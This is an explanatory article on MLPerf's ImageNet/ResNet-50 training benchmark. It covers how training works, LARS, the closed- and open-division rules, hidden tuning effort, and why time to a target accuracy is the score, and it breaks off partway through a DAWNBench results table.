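# MLPerf's ImageNet training benchmark and training time as a measure of progress in machine learning

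## What training on ImageNet involves and what MLPerf is

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a computer system takes to train a fixed machine-learning model to a fixed accuracy. From 2018 to 2024, one of its tasks was to train ResNet-50, a neural network that recognises what a photograph shows, on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Chip makers, cloud companies and server builders enter their systems, and MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, publishes the times. Those times have fallen a great deal, and people cite them as evidence of progress in machine learning.

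### How a network learns to classify images

An image classifier takes in a picture's pixel values and computes a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its prediction. The classifier computes these scores through layers of arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that produce correct predictions. It starts from random weights and repeats a short cycle many thousands of times.

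The system draws a minibatch, a group of perhaps 256 training images, and runs the network on all of them. A formula called the loss function boils the scores down to one number, L, which is large when the network gives the correct labels low scores. The system then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which holds for every weight w the slope ∂L/∂w: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Finally each weight takes a small step against its slope:

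w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and engineers usually lower it during training. The method is called stochastic gradient descent. It is "stochastic" because each minibatch is a random sample and gives only an estimate of the slope over the whole collection.

Practical versions add momentum, a running total of past gradients that smooths the path. Even this small addition leaves room for disagreement. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, the paper that introduced MLPerf, point out that software frameworks implement it in two ways. With α as the share of the old total that survives each step, the framework Caffe computes

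momentum ← α · momentum + η · ∂L/∂w, then w ← w − momentum

while PyTorch and TensorFlow compute

momentum ← α · momentum + ∂L/∂w, then w ← w − η · momentum

The two versions take the same steps as long as the learning rate η stays constant. With a constant slope of 1, α = 0.9 and η = 0.1, both settle into steps of size 1. If an engineer then cuts η to 0.01, the next step in the first version has size 0.91, because the old total still includes the old learning rate. In the second version the new rate applies to the whole total, so the step shrinks to 0.1. Mattson and colleagues call the difference tiny in many cases, but it can hinder training with large minibatches. Details of this kind have to be settled if two companies are to train the same model in the same way.

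One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and a training run takes dozens of them. At intervals, the system pauses training to test the network on validation images, which are kept out of the training set, because a network can do well on images it has trained on and badly on new ones. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. Because the starting weights and the order of the images are random, two runs with identical settings reach a given accuracy at different times.

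### ImageNet and ResNet-50

MLPerf used the version of ImageNet from a 2012 image-recognition competition. It has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, which range from dog breeds to household objects. Random guessing would score 0.1% top-1 accuracy. From its second round on, MLPerf stopped timing a run when the network reached 75.9%, which is 37,950 of the 50,000 validation images classified correctly.

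A ResNet, or residual network, is a neural network whose layers are grouped into blocks. A shortcut adds each block's input to its output, so the block only has to compute a correction to its input. These shortcuts make very deep networks trainable. ResNet-50 has fifty layers with weights and about 25 million weights in total.

Mattson and colleagues chose the task because image classification was already the most common way to evaluate machine-learning systems, and because networks built for it also serve as the first stage of programs that detect objects or write captions. But they count at least five slightly different networks that went by the name ResNet-50, which made it hard to compare companies' training times.

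### Spreading one job over many accelerators

In MLPerf's first round, according to Mattson and colleagues, ResNet-50 took about 64 epochs to reach the target with minibatches of about 4,000 images. At 4,096 images per minibatch, an epoch takes about 313 updates, and the whole run takes about 20,000 updates and processes some 82 million images. A single chip would take a long time to do this, so large systems divide the work among many accelerators, which are chips built or used for machine-learning arithmetic, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

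The usual way to divide training among accelerators is data parallelism. Each accelerator holds an identical copy of the weights. For each update, the system splits the minibatch into equal shares; with 16 accelerators and 4,096 images, each gets 256. Each accelerator computes the gradient on its share, then the accelerators exchange their gradients over the network that links them and take the average. This average equals the gradient of the whole minibatch, apart from small effects of layers that compute statistics within each share. All the accelerators apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

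Adding accelerators gives each one a smaller share of the minibatch, but the gradient they must exchange stays the same size, one number for each of the 25 million weights. With 1,024 accelerators and the same minibatch, each chip would handle only four images before an exchange as large as before. Operators of big systems therefore enlarge the minibatch to keep each chip busy between exchanges. However, as Mattson and colleagues explain, larger minibatches call for a different learning rate and can need more epochs to reach the same accuracy. Doubling the accelerators therefore usually does not halve the training time.

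### Where MLPerf came from

MLPerf began in May 2018 as a small cooperative. Goyal, Narang and colleagues (2018) presented the project that June in *A Benchmark for Machine Learning from an Academic/Industry Cooperative*, whose slides list researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Several of these groups had already built their own benchmarks, including Stanford's DAWNBench, a contest that measured how long it took to train a model to a set accuracy.

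In *The Vision Behind MLPerf*, a talk from December 2018, Reddi said that people were comparing machine-learning hardware "surprisingly badly". A typical test measured how many examples per second a chip could process, using synthetic data and ignoring accuracy, and outsiders had no good way to reproduce the result.

MLPerf's founders modelled it on two older consortia, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which had set the common tests for Unix servers since the 1980s, and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which had done the same for databases. They took three things from SPEC in particular. First, MLPerf times a whole training run, as SPEC timed whole applications. Earlier computer benchmarks, as Goyal and colleagues recount, had timed mixes of instructions, toy programs or short kernels of code. Second, MLPerf adopted SPEC's form of organisation,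 a cooperative of companies and universities that later became an independent non-profit. Third, the founders planned to keep revising the tests. SPEC replaced its own in 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2017 to keep them useful, and MLPerf's founders expected to revise theirs even faster because models changed every few months and hardware kept outgrowing the problems.

They also adopted the belief that benchmarks help drive progress. The announcement of MLPerf's first results credits SPEC with helping to improve processor performance 1.6 times a year for 15 years, which compounds to more than a thousandfold. In a slide on the same history, Reddi is more careful, writing that SPEC "coincides with (caused?)" the golden age of microprocessors. That caution is justified, because transistors were shrinking throughout those years and processors would have become faster whatever benchmark was used.

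MLPerf differs from conventional computer benchmarks in two ways. In a conventional benchmark, every competitor can often run the same program. Mattson and colleagues found this impossible for training, where hardware and software are so diverse that competitors need their own code and sometimes their own settings. MLPerf also has no summary score. Its founders had planned one, a geometric mean over all the tasks, but dropped it because no weighting of the tasks would suit every buyer and many companies enter only some of them. MLPerf therefore reports its ImageNet result separately.

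By December 2018 the cooperative already had the support of more than thirty companies and of researchers from seven universities. Goyal and colleagues had planned to hand the benchmark to an independent organisation by version 1.0. When that version appeared in 2021, its publisher was MLCommons, which described itself as an open engineering consortium and now has more than 125 members and affiliates.

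### How a round works

MLPerf runs in rounds, each with a deadline, a review, a publication date and a version number such as v0.5. The MLPerf Training working group, whose members come mostly from industry, aims for a round about every six months, according to its MLCommons page, *MLPerf Training*.

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), the slides for a conference talk on the paper, describes how a company takes part. The company downloads the reference implementation, MLPerf's own code for the task, which defines the model and the training procedure but is not tuned for speed. Its engineers reimplement the task for their own hardware and, within the limits set by the rules, tune the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training. They run the training a required number of times and upload their code and the log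 of every run by the deadline.

After the deadline, submitters review one another's entries and raise objections. During this period, a company may adopt a rival's hyperparameters and resubmit if it changes nothing else. This rule keeps smaller firms from losing just because they could not afford a long search for good settings. MLPerf then publishes the results with the logs and code. Entries in the closed division must use a model and procedure equivalent to the reference so that they can be compared. The open division lets companies change both as long as they keep the data and the quality metric.

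Review by competitors is useful because each has a reason to catch the others bending a rule. But it also means that the companies being tested help to write the test. The open code and logs give some protection against that, because outsiders can check the entries too. MLCommons also keeps a public log of results it has modified or struck out after publication.

### The rounds from 2018 to 2026

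The suite changed even before its first results. The list that Goyal and colleagues showed in June 2018 included speech recognition and the classification of short texts by sentiment. By December both had gone, and a second object detector and a second translation model had taken their places. Image classification on ImageNet was on both lists. The main dates since then are these:

- v0.5, 12 December 2018. Hölzle (2018), in *MLPerf benchmark establishes that Google Cloud offers the most accessible scale*, presented the first results from Google's side. Only Nvidia, Google and Intel took part, as AIwire (2018) reported, and all three stayed in the closed division.
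- v0.6, 10 July 2019. The consortium had grown to more than 40 companies, according to the release in HPCwire (2019).
- v0.7, 2020. This was the third round.
- v1.0, 30 June 2021, the date of the message in which Kanter (2021), in *Congratulations*, told members that the results were live. The round had more than 650 results and new tasks in speech recognition and medical imaging.
- v1.1 to v4.1, from 2021 to 2024. The results page of MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* gives v4.1 as the latest version with an ImageNet task.
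- v5.0, June 2025. MLCommons (2025) introduced the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. ImageNet had left the suite.
- v5.1, 12 November 2025. MLPerf replaced two more tasks with newer ones, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reported.
- v6.0, 16 June 2026. Twenty-four organisations entered 95 different systems, according to MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026), a reissued press release. The two new tasks were both language models.
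- v6.1, 16 November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) listed seven tasks, five of them on language models, one on image generation and one on recommendation. The largest entries used 10,240 GPUs, by the account of Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*.

The ImageNet times therefore form a closed series, six years long, for a network that dates from 2015. Between the first two rounds, six months apart, Mattson and colleagues found that the best times on systems of a fixed size improved although the underlying hardware had not changed. They attributed this partly to better benchmark code and changes in the rules, but mostly, they believed, to improvements in software that ordinary users also run. Times can also fall because a company buys newer chips or connects more of them. With so many possible causes, the question is what we can learn about progress in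 machine learning from a falling training time.

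## How MLPerf defines the ImageNet task

A falling training time is evidence of better systems only if every system did the same job. MLPerf's closed division therefore fixes most of the job in advance: the images, the network, the training procedure and the accuracy at which training ends. MLCommons' public repository, *MLPerf Training Reference Implementations*, holds a reference implementation that sets all of this out in working code, along with scripts that download the data and run and time the training. Competitors' programs must match the reference implementation mathematically.

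### The network: ResNet-50 v1.5

MLPerf uses version 1.5 of ResNet-50, and the version matters. Most of the network's fifty layers are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image or an earlier layer's output and compute a weighted sum at each position. ResNet-50 arranges its convolutions in blocks of three. Each block has a 1×1 convolution, which processes one position at a time, then a 3×3 convolution, which combines each position with its neighbours, and then another 1×1. At several points, the network also halves the height and width of the data by applying one convolution only at every other position.

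Mattson and colleagues name three choices that set v1.5 apart from other variants:

- The 3×3 convolution does the halving.
- The shortcut joins the rest of the block after batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and spread over a group of images.
- The shortcut in the first block has no 1×1 convolution of its own.

In the original version, v1, the first 1×1 convolution halves the resolution, so it skips three quarters of the positions. NVIDIA estimates that halving the resolution in the 3×3 convolution instead, as v1.5 does, adds about half a percentage point of top-1 accuracy and reduces the number of images processed per second by about 5%. A company that timed v1 would look about 5% faster than a rival that timed v1.5 on the same chip, but its network would be slightly less accurate. At least five such variants were in use under one name, so nobody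 could tell how much of the gap between two announced times came from the hardware.

Training procedures and final accuracies also differed. In *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017), You, Gitman and Ginsburg measured their speed-ups from a ResNet-50 baseline of 73% top-1 accuracy, while other groups reported 75%. They attribute the difference to their minimal data augmentation and to the other groups' more elaborate testing, which combined several crops of each image. *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (2019), from a team at Fujitsu, reports training ResNet-50 to 75.08% in 74.7 seconds and compares this with earlier records with accuracies from 74.9% to 76.3%. The 1.4-point gap between the lowest and highest of those accuracies is 700 validation images, and closing it takes extra training, so the times in such a comparison reflect different amounts of work.

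### Images, starting weights and fixed settings

All entries use the same ImageNet training and validation images. The closed division also prescribes data augmentation, which means making random changes to each training image so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021), a Google study that rebuilt the closed-division task, lists the steps. The program picks a random rectangle within the photograph, decodes that part of the file, resizes it to the network's input size, flips it left to right at random and converts the pixel values to the right number type. Competitors must also go through the images in an order equivalent to the reference implementation's.

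The rules also prescribe how to draw the random starting weights. Batch normalization multiplies its result by a trainable factor, γ. The training program behind the fastest entries, which Nado and colleagues analyzed, starts γ at zero in the last batch normalization of each block. Because v1.5 adds the shortcut after this step, each block contributes nothing at first, and the network learns its corrections gradually. The same program uses weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, at a strength of 0.0001. It also uses label smoothing of 0.1, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct label during training and spreads it over all the classes.

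Nado and colleagues found that these seemingly minor settings determine whether a fast run succeeds. Changing one setting at a time in their best configuration usually lowered the median accuracy over 50 runs by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, enough to miss MLPerf's target. For example, they missed the target when they applied weight decay to every variable. The fast program does not apply it to the batch-normalization parameters or the bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its sums).

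### The quality target

In the first round, v0.5, training ended when the network reached 74.9% top-1 accuracy on the validation images. Mattson and colleagues chose targets near the state of the art for each model and data set, based on experiments with the reference code. They set some slightly below the best published results so that runs would reach them reliably and in any software framework.

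Mattson and colleagues decided against a much lower accuracy target, although it would have made the benchmark cheaper to enter by shortening each run. First, some shortcuts harm a network only late in training. For instance, arithmetic with fewer digits per number speeds up every step, but the loss of accuracy may show only after tens of epochs, and an early finish would hide it. Second, accuracy is erratic early in training. When they trained the v0.5 reference five times for 100 epochs with identical settings and different random seeds, accuracy fluctuated considerably more during the first 30 epochs than it did later. If runs had ended in that phase, much of the finishing time would have depended on chance.

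For v0.6, MLPerf raised the target to 75.9%, which requires a model to classify 500 more validation images correctly. According to the release in HPCwire, the change brought the target closer to the state of the art for the model and data, and lengthened ResNet times. Comparing times from the first two rounds directly therefore understates the improvement. Fujitsu's 75.08% run, made between the two rounds, would have met the old target but not the new one.

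MLPerf's 75.9% accuracy target is about one point below what ResNet-50 can reach with more than twice the training, and competitors tune their runs to only just reach it. Nado and colleagues ran the best published large-minibatch settings 50 times, for 64 epochs each. The median accuracy was 75.97%, and 35 of the 50 runs reached the target. When they increased the number of updates from 2,512 to 6,000, the same network reached 76.7% to 76.9%.

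The figure stayed at 75.9% for as long as the task ran. MLCommons' pages differ on which round was the last. One gives v4.1, but the code repository and *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* both list ResNet-50 for v4.0 and not for v4.1, so the last round was probably v4.0, from 2024.

### LARS, an optimizer for large minibatches

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In v0.5 it was stochastic gradient descent with momentum. In v0.6 MLPerf also allowed layer-wise adaptive rate scaling (LARS), because large systems needed larger minibatches than the original optimizer could handle well.

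If the minibatch grows tenfold and the number of epochs stays the same, the network gets a tenth of the updates, so the usual remedy is to multiply the learning rate by ten. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) combined this scaling with a warm-up, a few epochs in which the learning rate climbs gradually to its full value, and ResNet-50 kept its accuracy up to minibatches of about 8,000 images. Yang You and colleagues found that high learning rates made training unstable on AlexNet, an older network, and the best accuracy they could get at the same minibatch size fell from 58% to 44.8%.

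They traced the problem to differences between layers. A step's effect depends on its size relative to the weights it changes, and a single learning rate gives very different relative steps in different layers. For each layer, they measured the length (the square root of the sum of the squares) of the weight vector, ‖w‖, and of the gradient, ‖g‖. After one update of a version of AlexNet, ‖w‖ was about 6 times ‖g‖ in the first convolution and about 1,300 times ‖g‖ in one of the last layers. At a learning rate of 10, the step in the first convolution would be longer than the weight vector, while the later layer would change by less than 1%.

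LARS gives each layer a learning rate of its own, λ:

λ = c · ‖w‖ / (‖g‖ + β · ‖w‖)

momentum ← α · momentum + η · λ · (g + β · w), then w ← w − momentum

Here η is the global learning rate, α the fraction of the old momentum kept at each step, β the weight decay and c a small constant, which You and colleagues set to 0.001 in their AlexNet runs. When β is tiny, ‖g‖ cancels out, so each new gradient moves a layer by about η · c · ‖w‖, whether the gradient is large or small. With η = 10 and c = 0.001, that is 1% of the length of the layer's weights.

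With LARS, Yang You and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to 73.0% accuracy at a minibatch of about 16,000, matching their baseline at 256, and to 72.3% at about 32,000. According to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, the idea of normalizing each layer separately later influenced LAMB, an optimizer for large language models.

MLPerf said it admitted LARS so that training could scale further. In v0.5, runs could need more than 80 epochs with minibatches of 16,000 images, compared with about 64 at 4,000. Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues (2019) report in *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* that the LARS reference reached the new, higher target in 72 epochs at 32,768 images. That is about 2,800 updates, with 32 images per update on each of 1,024 chips. Allowing LARS was one of the rule changes that helped v0.6 entries improve on v0.5.

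The LARS in MLPerf's reference differs slightly from the published version. In the momentum update, the reference applies the learning rate as PyTorch and TensorFlow do, while You and colleagues' formula applies it as Caffe does. Kumar and colleagues timed both on the same 1,024 chips. The reference version, which Google used for its official entry, took 76.9 seconds, and the published version took 72.4. With the published version, they also tried raising α from 0.9 to 0.929, shortening the warm-up and lowering the learning rate slightly, and that run took 64 epochs and 67.1 seconds. The v0.6 rules did not let closed-division submitters change α, so that run was not eligible.

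ResNet-50 can be trained with large minibatches without LARS. You and colleagues had not tried another optimizer on it at the same minibatch sizes, but Nado and colleagues did, using Nesterov momentum, a standard variation on momentum that dates from 1983. At 32,768 images and 64 epochs, it matched the LARS median of 75.97%. This took more than 700 tuning trials, and even their simplest configuration changed α, the weight decay, the label smoothing and the starting value of γ. Under the list that Mattson and colleagues give, a closed-division submitter could change none of these for ResNet-50, so LARS was the practical route to a large minibatch.

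### What a submitter may change

The table sets out the rules for ResNet-50 as they stood from v0.6.

| Part of the task | Closed division | Open division |
|---|---|---|
| Data set and quality metric | Same as the reference | Same as the reference |
| Network | ResNet-50 v1.5 | Any |
| Starting weights, augmentation, image order | Equivalent to the reference | Any |
| Optimizer | Momentum or LARS | Any |
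| Minibatch size | Submitter's choice | Submitter's choice |
| Learning-rate schedule | Adjustable within the rules | Any |
| Other hyperparameters, such as α | Fixed unless the rules list them | Any |
| Chips, framework, code | Submitter's choice | Submitter's choice |
| Number formats | From an approved list | Any |

Submitters must be free to choose the minibatch size because systems range from a few chips to thousands, and they have to adjust the learning rate to match. Mattson and colleagues fixed most of the other settings to limit how much searching submitters had to do, in fairness to smaller firms. Submitters can also choose among many number formats. Dell Technologies, a regular submitter, lists ten approved for v3.0, from 64-bit down to 4-bit.

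A start-up that trains v1.5 on its own new chip, with its own software, 16-bit numbers, LARS, a minibatch of 10,240 and a learning-rate schedule that the rules allow, can enter the run in the closed division. If its engineers move the halving of resolution back to the 1×1 convolution to gain 5% in speed, the network is v1 and the run belongs in the open division.

MLPerf still limits tuning to a short list of hyperparameters. For the Llama 3.1 8B language-model task in v5.1, AMD reports three: batch size, learning rate and the number of warm-up samples.

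### Borrowing a rival's settings

The rule that lets submitters adopt a rival's hyperparameters works only if settings that are good on one machine are also good on another. This was not obvious, because chips round numbers differently and software libraries compute the same layer in different ways. As a result, training runs that use the same recipe on two machines diverge slightly from the first update on.

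Mattson and colleagues report that submitters in the first two rounds improved several entries by borrowing hyperparameters. Training with borrowed hyperparameters still reached the target when they were moved between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, between software libraries, and between number formats. The formats included the 32-bit FP32 and two 16-bit formats, FP16 and bfloat16, which divide their bits differently between range and precision. In their slides, Mattson and colleagues call hyperparameters "surprisingly portable at similar scales".

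The finding is limited because submitters mostly borrowed hyperparameters from systems of about the same size, which used similar minibatches. A firm whose machine is much larger or smaller than anyone else's has no comparable system to borrow from. Mattson and colleagues also don't report how many entries used borrowed hyperparameters or how many attempts to borrow them failed, so their evidence shows that borrowing can work across very different chips, but not how often it does.

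### The open division and Fujitsu's entry

Fujitsu submitted the open division's first entry in v0.6, and it was the only open entry that round. According to The Register's *Congrats, Nvidia and Google*, Fujitsu trained ResNet-50 in 1.1 minutes on 2,048 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs. The best closed-division times were 1.28 minutes, on 1,024 of Google's TPUs, and 1.33 minutes, on 1,536 V100s in an Nvidia system.

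MLPerf's David Kanter told The Register that Fujitsu had changed hyperparameters that the closed division fixes. The network itself was not new. The entry shows what looser rules allow on familiar hardware, but not how much of the gain came from the rules, because Fujitsu also used a third more GPUs than Nvidia. Fujitsu's run was faster but used about 10% more GPU time, at about 2,250 GPU-minutes against 2,040 for Nvidia. Extra chips normally bring diminishing returns, and the freer settings may have helped Fujitsu make good use of all 2,048. Google's 67.1-second run is a cleaner test because breaking the closed rules cut the time by 13% on the same chips.

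Readers comparing the 1.1- and 1.28-minute times need to know that the runs followed different rules. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares MLPerf results to state any differences in division or version. They also forbid comparing MLPerf results with results from outside MLPerf, a kind of comparison that ResNet-50's many variants had made unreliable.

### Tuning effort that the clock leaves out

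The published time covers only the official runs, not the months a company may spend searching for the settings it uses in them. If that search takes a lot of computing, the published time understates the resources needed for training and favours whoever can run the most experiments.

There is good evidence that the search takes a lot of computing time. *Accelerating ResNet-50 Training on the IPU for MLPerf* (Krell, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Graphcore, a British chip company, prepared its v1.1 entry. Between 2020 and late 2021, Graphcore raised the speed of its 16-chip system from about 16,000 images per second to 30,000 and cut training from about 65 epochs to 38. Together these changes made training 3.2 times as fast, and the cut in epochs contributed nearly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The team tracked more than 2,600 experiments, which would have occupied the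 machine for 51 days if each had taken as long as the final result, 28.3 minutes.

MLPerf's restrictions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. The rules limit which hyperparameters a company can tune, but not how many times it can try. Nado and colleagues point out that the rules also don't limit how often a company can repeat its official set of runs and keep the best set. However, MLCommons scales up the time of results that needed fewer epochs than the reference with the same hyperparameters, which removes much of the benefit of a lucky run.

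Borrowed settings and open code help firms that do less searching of their own. Nado and colleagues found the hidden tricks behind the fastest LARS runs by reading code that MLPerf had made public. Copied settings are not always enough. Graphcore's engineers wanted to train in 44 epochs, as earlier competitors had, but first had to change batch normalization to pool statistics from several chips.

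Someone who only wants a trained network can skip much of this search. Krell and colleagues note that people usually train for about 90 epochs, and that Graphcore's original, simpler form of normalization worked perfectly at 65 or more. Nado and colleagues found that with 6,000 updates, several optimizers passed 75.9% accuracy at a minibatch of 32,768 after minimal tuning. Results become sensitive to the settings when competitors push the number of epochs towards its minimum. A user who skips most of the tuning should therefore not expect the record time, and anyone who wants comparable speed on a new network has to do a search that MLPerf's training times don't include.

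Nado and colleagues argued that a fair comparison of optimizers would need a contest whose entrants do not know all the tasks in advance, and pointed to an MLCommons working group on algorithmic efficiency as a start. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which Peter Mattson co-wrote, counts the tuning protocol as part of a training algorithm, along with the update rule and the learning-rate schedule.

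## Why the score is the time to reach a target accuracy

MLPerf's founders could have picked a cheaper score. Once the rules fix the network and the images, an engineer can run a system for a few minutes and count how many images it processes per second, without finishing the training. Most earlier benchmarks scored systems in roughly this way. MLPerf instead times a complete run to the quality target. Mattson and colleagues justify this with an argument that has three premises:

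1. Some changes that let a system process more images per second lower the accuracy that the network finally reaches.
2. The damage may appear only late in training, so a short test can miss it.
3. Large systems need large minibatches, and large minibatches can change the number of epochs that training takes.

If these are true, only a complete run to a fixed accuracy compares systems fairly.

### Speed-ups that harm the network

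Number formats illustrate the first premise. Chips calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, so switching raises throughput at once. But many gradients are so small that a 16-bit format rounds them to zero. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, note that a naive switch stops training from converging. Engineers avoid this with loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large constant to keep the gradients within range. The methods of the time generally failed with 8-bit numbers. A test lasting a few minutes would have shown only the gain in speed, because the damage comes late.

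The combined effect of several speed-ups is also hard to predict. *Introducing DAWNBench* (2017), the post in which the research group Stanford DAWN launched its contest, gives an example from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A method that computes only part of each gradient made training 3.1 times as fast, and 8-bit arithmetic made it 3 times as fast. Without trying the two together, nobody could tell whether training would be 9.3 times as fast or what accuracy would result.

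Minibatch size also affects training time. In *DAWNBench*, Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using one GPU and three minibatch sizes. Throughput was highest with 2,048 images per minibatch, but the network reached its highest accuracy in the fewest epochs with 32. With 256, it reached 93.38%, which was 0.43 percentage points below the best result with 32, but it got there 1.9 times as fast. An engineer who looked only at throughput or only at epochs would not have chosen 256, although it was a reasonable compromise.

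Researchers disagree about whether large minibatches must reduce accuracy. *Tula* (2026) reports that AlexNet's test accuracy fell from 82% to 37% as the minibatch grew from 128 to 2,048 images. MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, fell from 80% to 20% as the minibatch grew from 256 to 8,192. But Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, found no evidence that larger minibatches necessarily make a network worse. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, data set and training algorithm, and tuned the settings separately for each minibatch size. They attribute much of the disagreement to how carefully earlier researchers tuned each size and how long they trained. Drops as steep as AlexNet's are therefore probably partly avoidable, as Nado and colleagues' heavily tuned ResNet-50 runs suggest.

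Whoever is right, the case for MLPerf's score requires only that raising throughput can lower accuracy, because a buyer comparing two throughput figures can't tell whether accuracy fell. When the score is the time to reach a fixed accuracy, a badly tuned run takes longer or never reaches the target.

### More images per second, but more images to process

Leaving aside the pauses for validation, training time is

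time = epochs × images per epoch ÷ images per second

Throughput is only the last of these terms. In v0.5, ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs (82 million images) with minibatches of about 4,000 images, and could need 80 or more (at least 102 million images) with minibatches of 16,000. Mattson and colleagues put the increase in computation at 30%, which implies about 83 epochs and 106 million images.

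Suppose a system processes 10,000 images per second at the smaller minibatch size and finishes in 137 minutes. If the larger minibatch doubles its throughput, it finishes in 89 minutes, which is 1.5 times as fast. If throughput rises to only 13,000 images per second, it still takes 137 minutes. At 12,000, the system processes 20% more images per second but takes 11 minutes longer than it did with the smaller minibatch.

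Coleman and colleagues found the same pattern in official v0.5 entries. For each of five tasks, they compared an entry on a single Nvidia DGX-1, a server with eight GPUs, with one at the scale of many such servers.

| Task | Servers | Images or other examples per minibatch | Epochs | Gain in throughput | Gain in training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image classification) | 1 → 80 | 4,000 → 16,000 | 63 → 82 | 28.2× | 21.6× |
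| SSD (object detection) | 1 → 8 | 1,200 → 2,000 | 49 → 55 | 4.6× | 4.1× |
| Mask R-CNN (object detection) | 1 → 8 | 32 → 128 | 13 → 14 | 4.2× | 3.9× |
| GNMT (translation) | 1 → 32 | 1,000 → 8,200 | 3 → 5 | 10.9× | 6.5× |
| Transformer (translation) | 1 → 24 | 10,000 → 492,000 | 2 → 6 | 10.9× | 3.6× |

In every row, dividing the gain in throughput by the growth in epochs gives the gain in time, as the formula predicts. The two translation tasks had the same gain in throughput, but GNMT's training time improved almost twice as much as the Transformer's, which needed three times as many epochs on the larger system.

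Beyond some size, a larger minibatch needs more epochs to reach the same error. Shallue and colleagues counted the weight updates a network needed to reach a set error at each minibatch size, and found a curve of the same shape for all 35 combinations of network, training algorithm and dataset. At first, doubling the minibatch halves the number of updates, so the number of epochs stays the same and training time falls in proportion to any gain in throughput. Then each doubling saves fewer updates. Eventually it saves none, so doubling the minibatch doubles the number of images to process, and even a system that doubled its throughput would finish no sooner. The size at which this happens varies widely with the network and training algorithm. *On the Computational Inefficiency of Large Batch Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Golmant, 2018) reports that the time to converge usually stopped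 improving at minibatches well below the largest that the systems of the day could handle.

Counting epochs would be misleading too. When the minibatch grows from 4,000 to 16,000 images, ResNet-50 processes 30% more images but needs only about 6,500 updates instead of 20,000. With enough accelerators, each update takes about as long as before, so the run finishes much sooner. For this reason, Shallue and colleagues reject the number of epochs as a measure of training time on large systems.

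### Other possible scores

For a fixed data set, time per epoch is the number of images divided by the throughput, so it contains the same information as throughput. Neither measures how many epochs the network needs to reach the target accuracy.

A chip's peak speed, the number of calculations it could do per second under ideal conditions, is an even weaker guide. The 80 servers in the table had 80 times the peak speed of one but processed images only 28 times as fast. Coleman and colleagues found that the GPUs in that entry spent about 65% of each epoch communicating. Even on a single accelerator, the entries they analyzed ran at as little as a tenth of peak speed.

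Microbenchmarks such as Baidu's DeepBench time single operations, like one convolution. They take little compute and measure hardware separately from differences in training method. Mattson and colleagues object that such tests leave out the time a system spends preparing images and the effect of consecutive layers competing for memory. The tests also cannot measure how number format or minibatch size affects accuracy, because no model is trained during the test.

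Most people associate ImageNet with the best accuracy that anyone has reached. According to AI Index (2021), Stanford's annual report on AI, a Google Brain model reached 90.2% top-1 accuracy in January 2021, and some leading systems of that period had trained on extra photographs from social media. Such a record is evidence of better networks and more data, but it doesn't include the training time or the hardware used. MLPerf holds accuracy fixed, so a falling MLPerf time is not evidence that networks have become better at recognising images.

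MLPerf's score also has drawbacks. It varies between identical runs, mainly because the number of epochs varies, and it takes a lot of computing to measure. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2021), who present a competing benchmark in *AIBench Training*, agree that a complete training session is necessary to see the effect on quality. But they point out that one session can take several weeks on a small system, and that chip designers often have only a simulation of their chip, which runs 10 to 1,000 times slower than the chip itself. AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019) gives a time of 14.06 hours for the ImageNet task on one V100 GPU. A simulator 1,000 times slower would need more than a year and a half. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend microbenchmarks and a small set of tasks for early designs, and complete runs of many tasks for anyone about to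 buy a system. They also see a problem with the largest machines, which now finish ImageNet in tens of seconds, too quickly to put them under sustained load.

### DAWNBench, the first contest on this score

Several papers had already reported the time their own systems took to reach a target accuracy when Stanford DAWN launched DAWNBench in November 2017. According to Coleman and colleagues, DAWNBench was the first benchmark competition with many entrants to use this measure, which they called time to accuracy. For ImageNet, the target was 93% top-5 accuracy. Entrants could choose the network, training method, software and hardware. The contest also ranked entries by training cost and by the time and cost of classifying images with the trained network. It had similar tasks for CIFAR-10 and for answering questions about a text.

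The organisers supplied the first entries themselves. Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training*, the full table of results, lists two from October 2017, which took 10 and 13 days to train ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on single cloud machines. The best times after that were these:

| Date | Entrant | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Google | Half of a TPU v2 Pod | 30 min 43 s |
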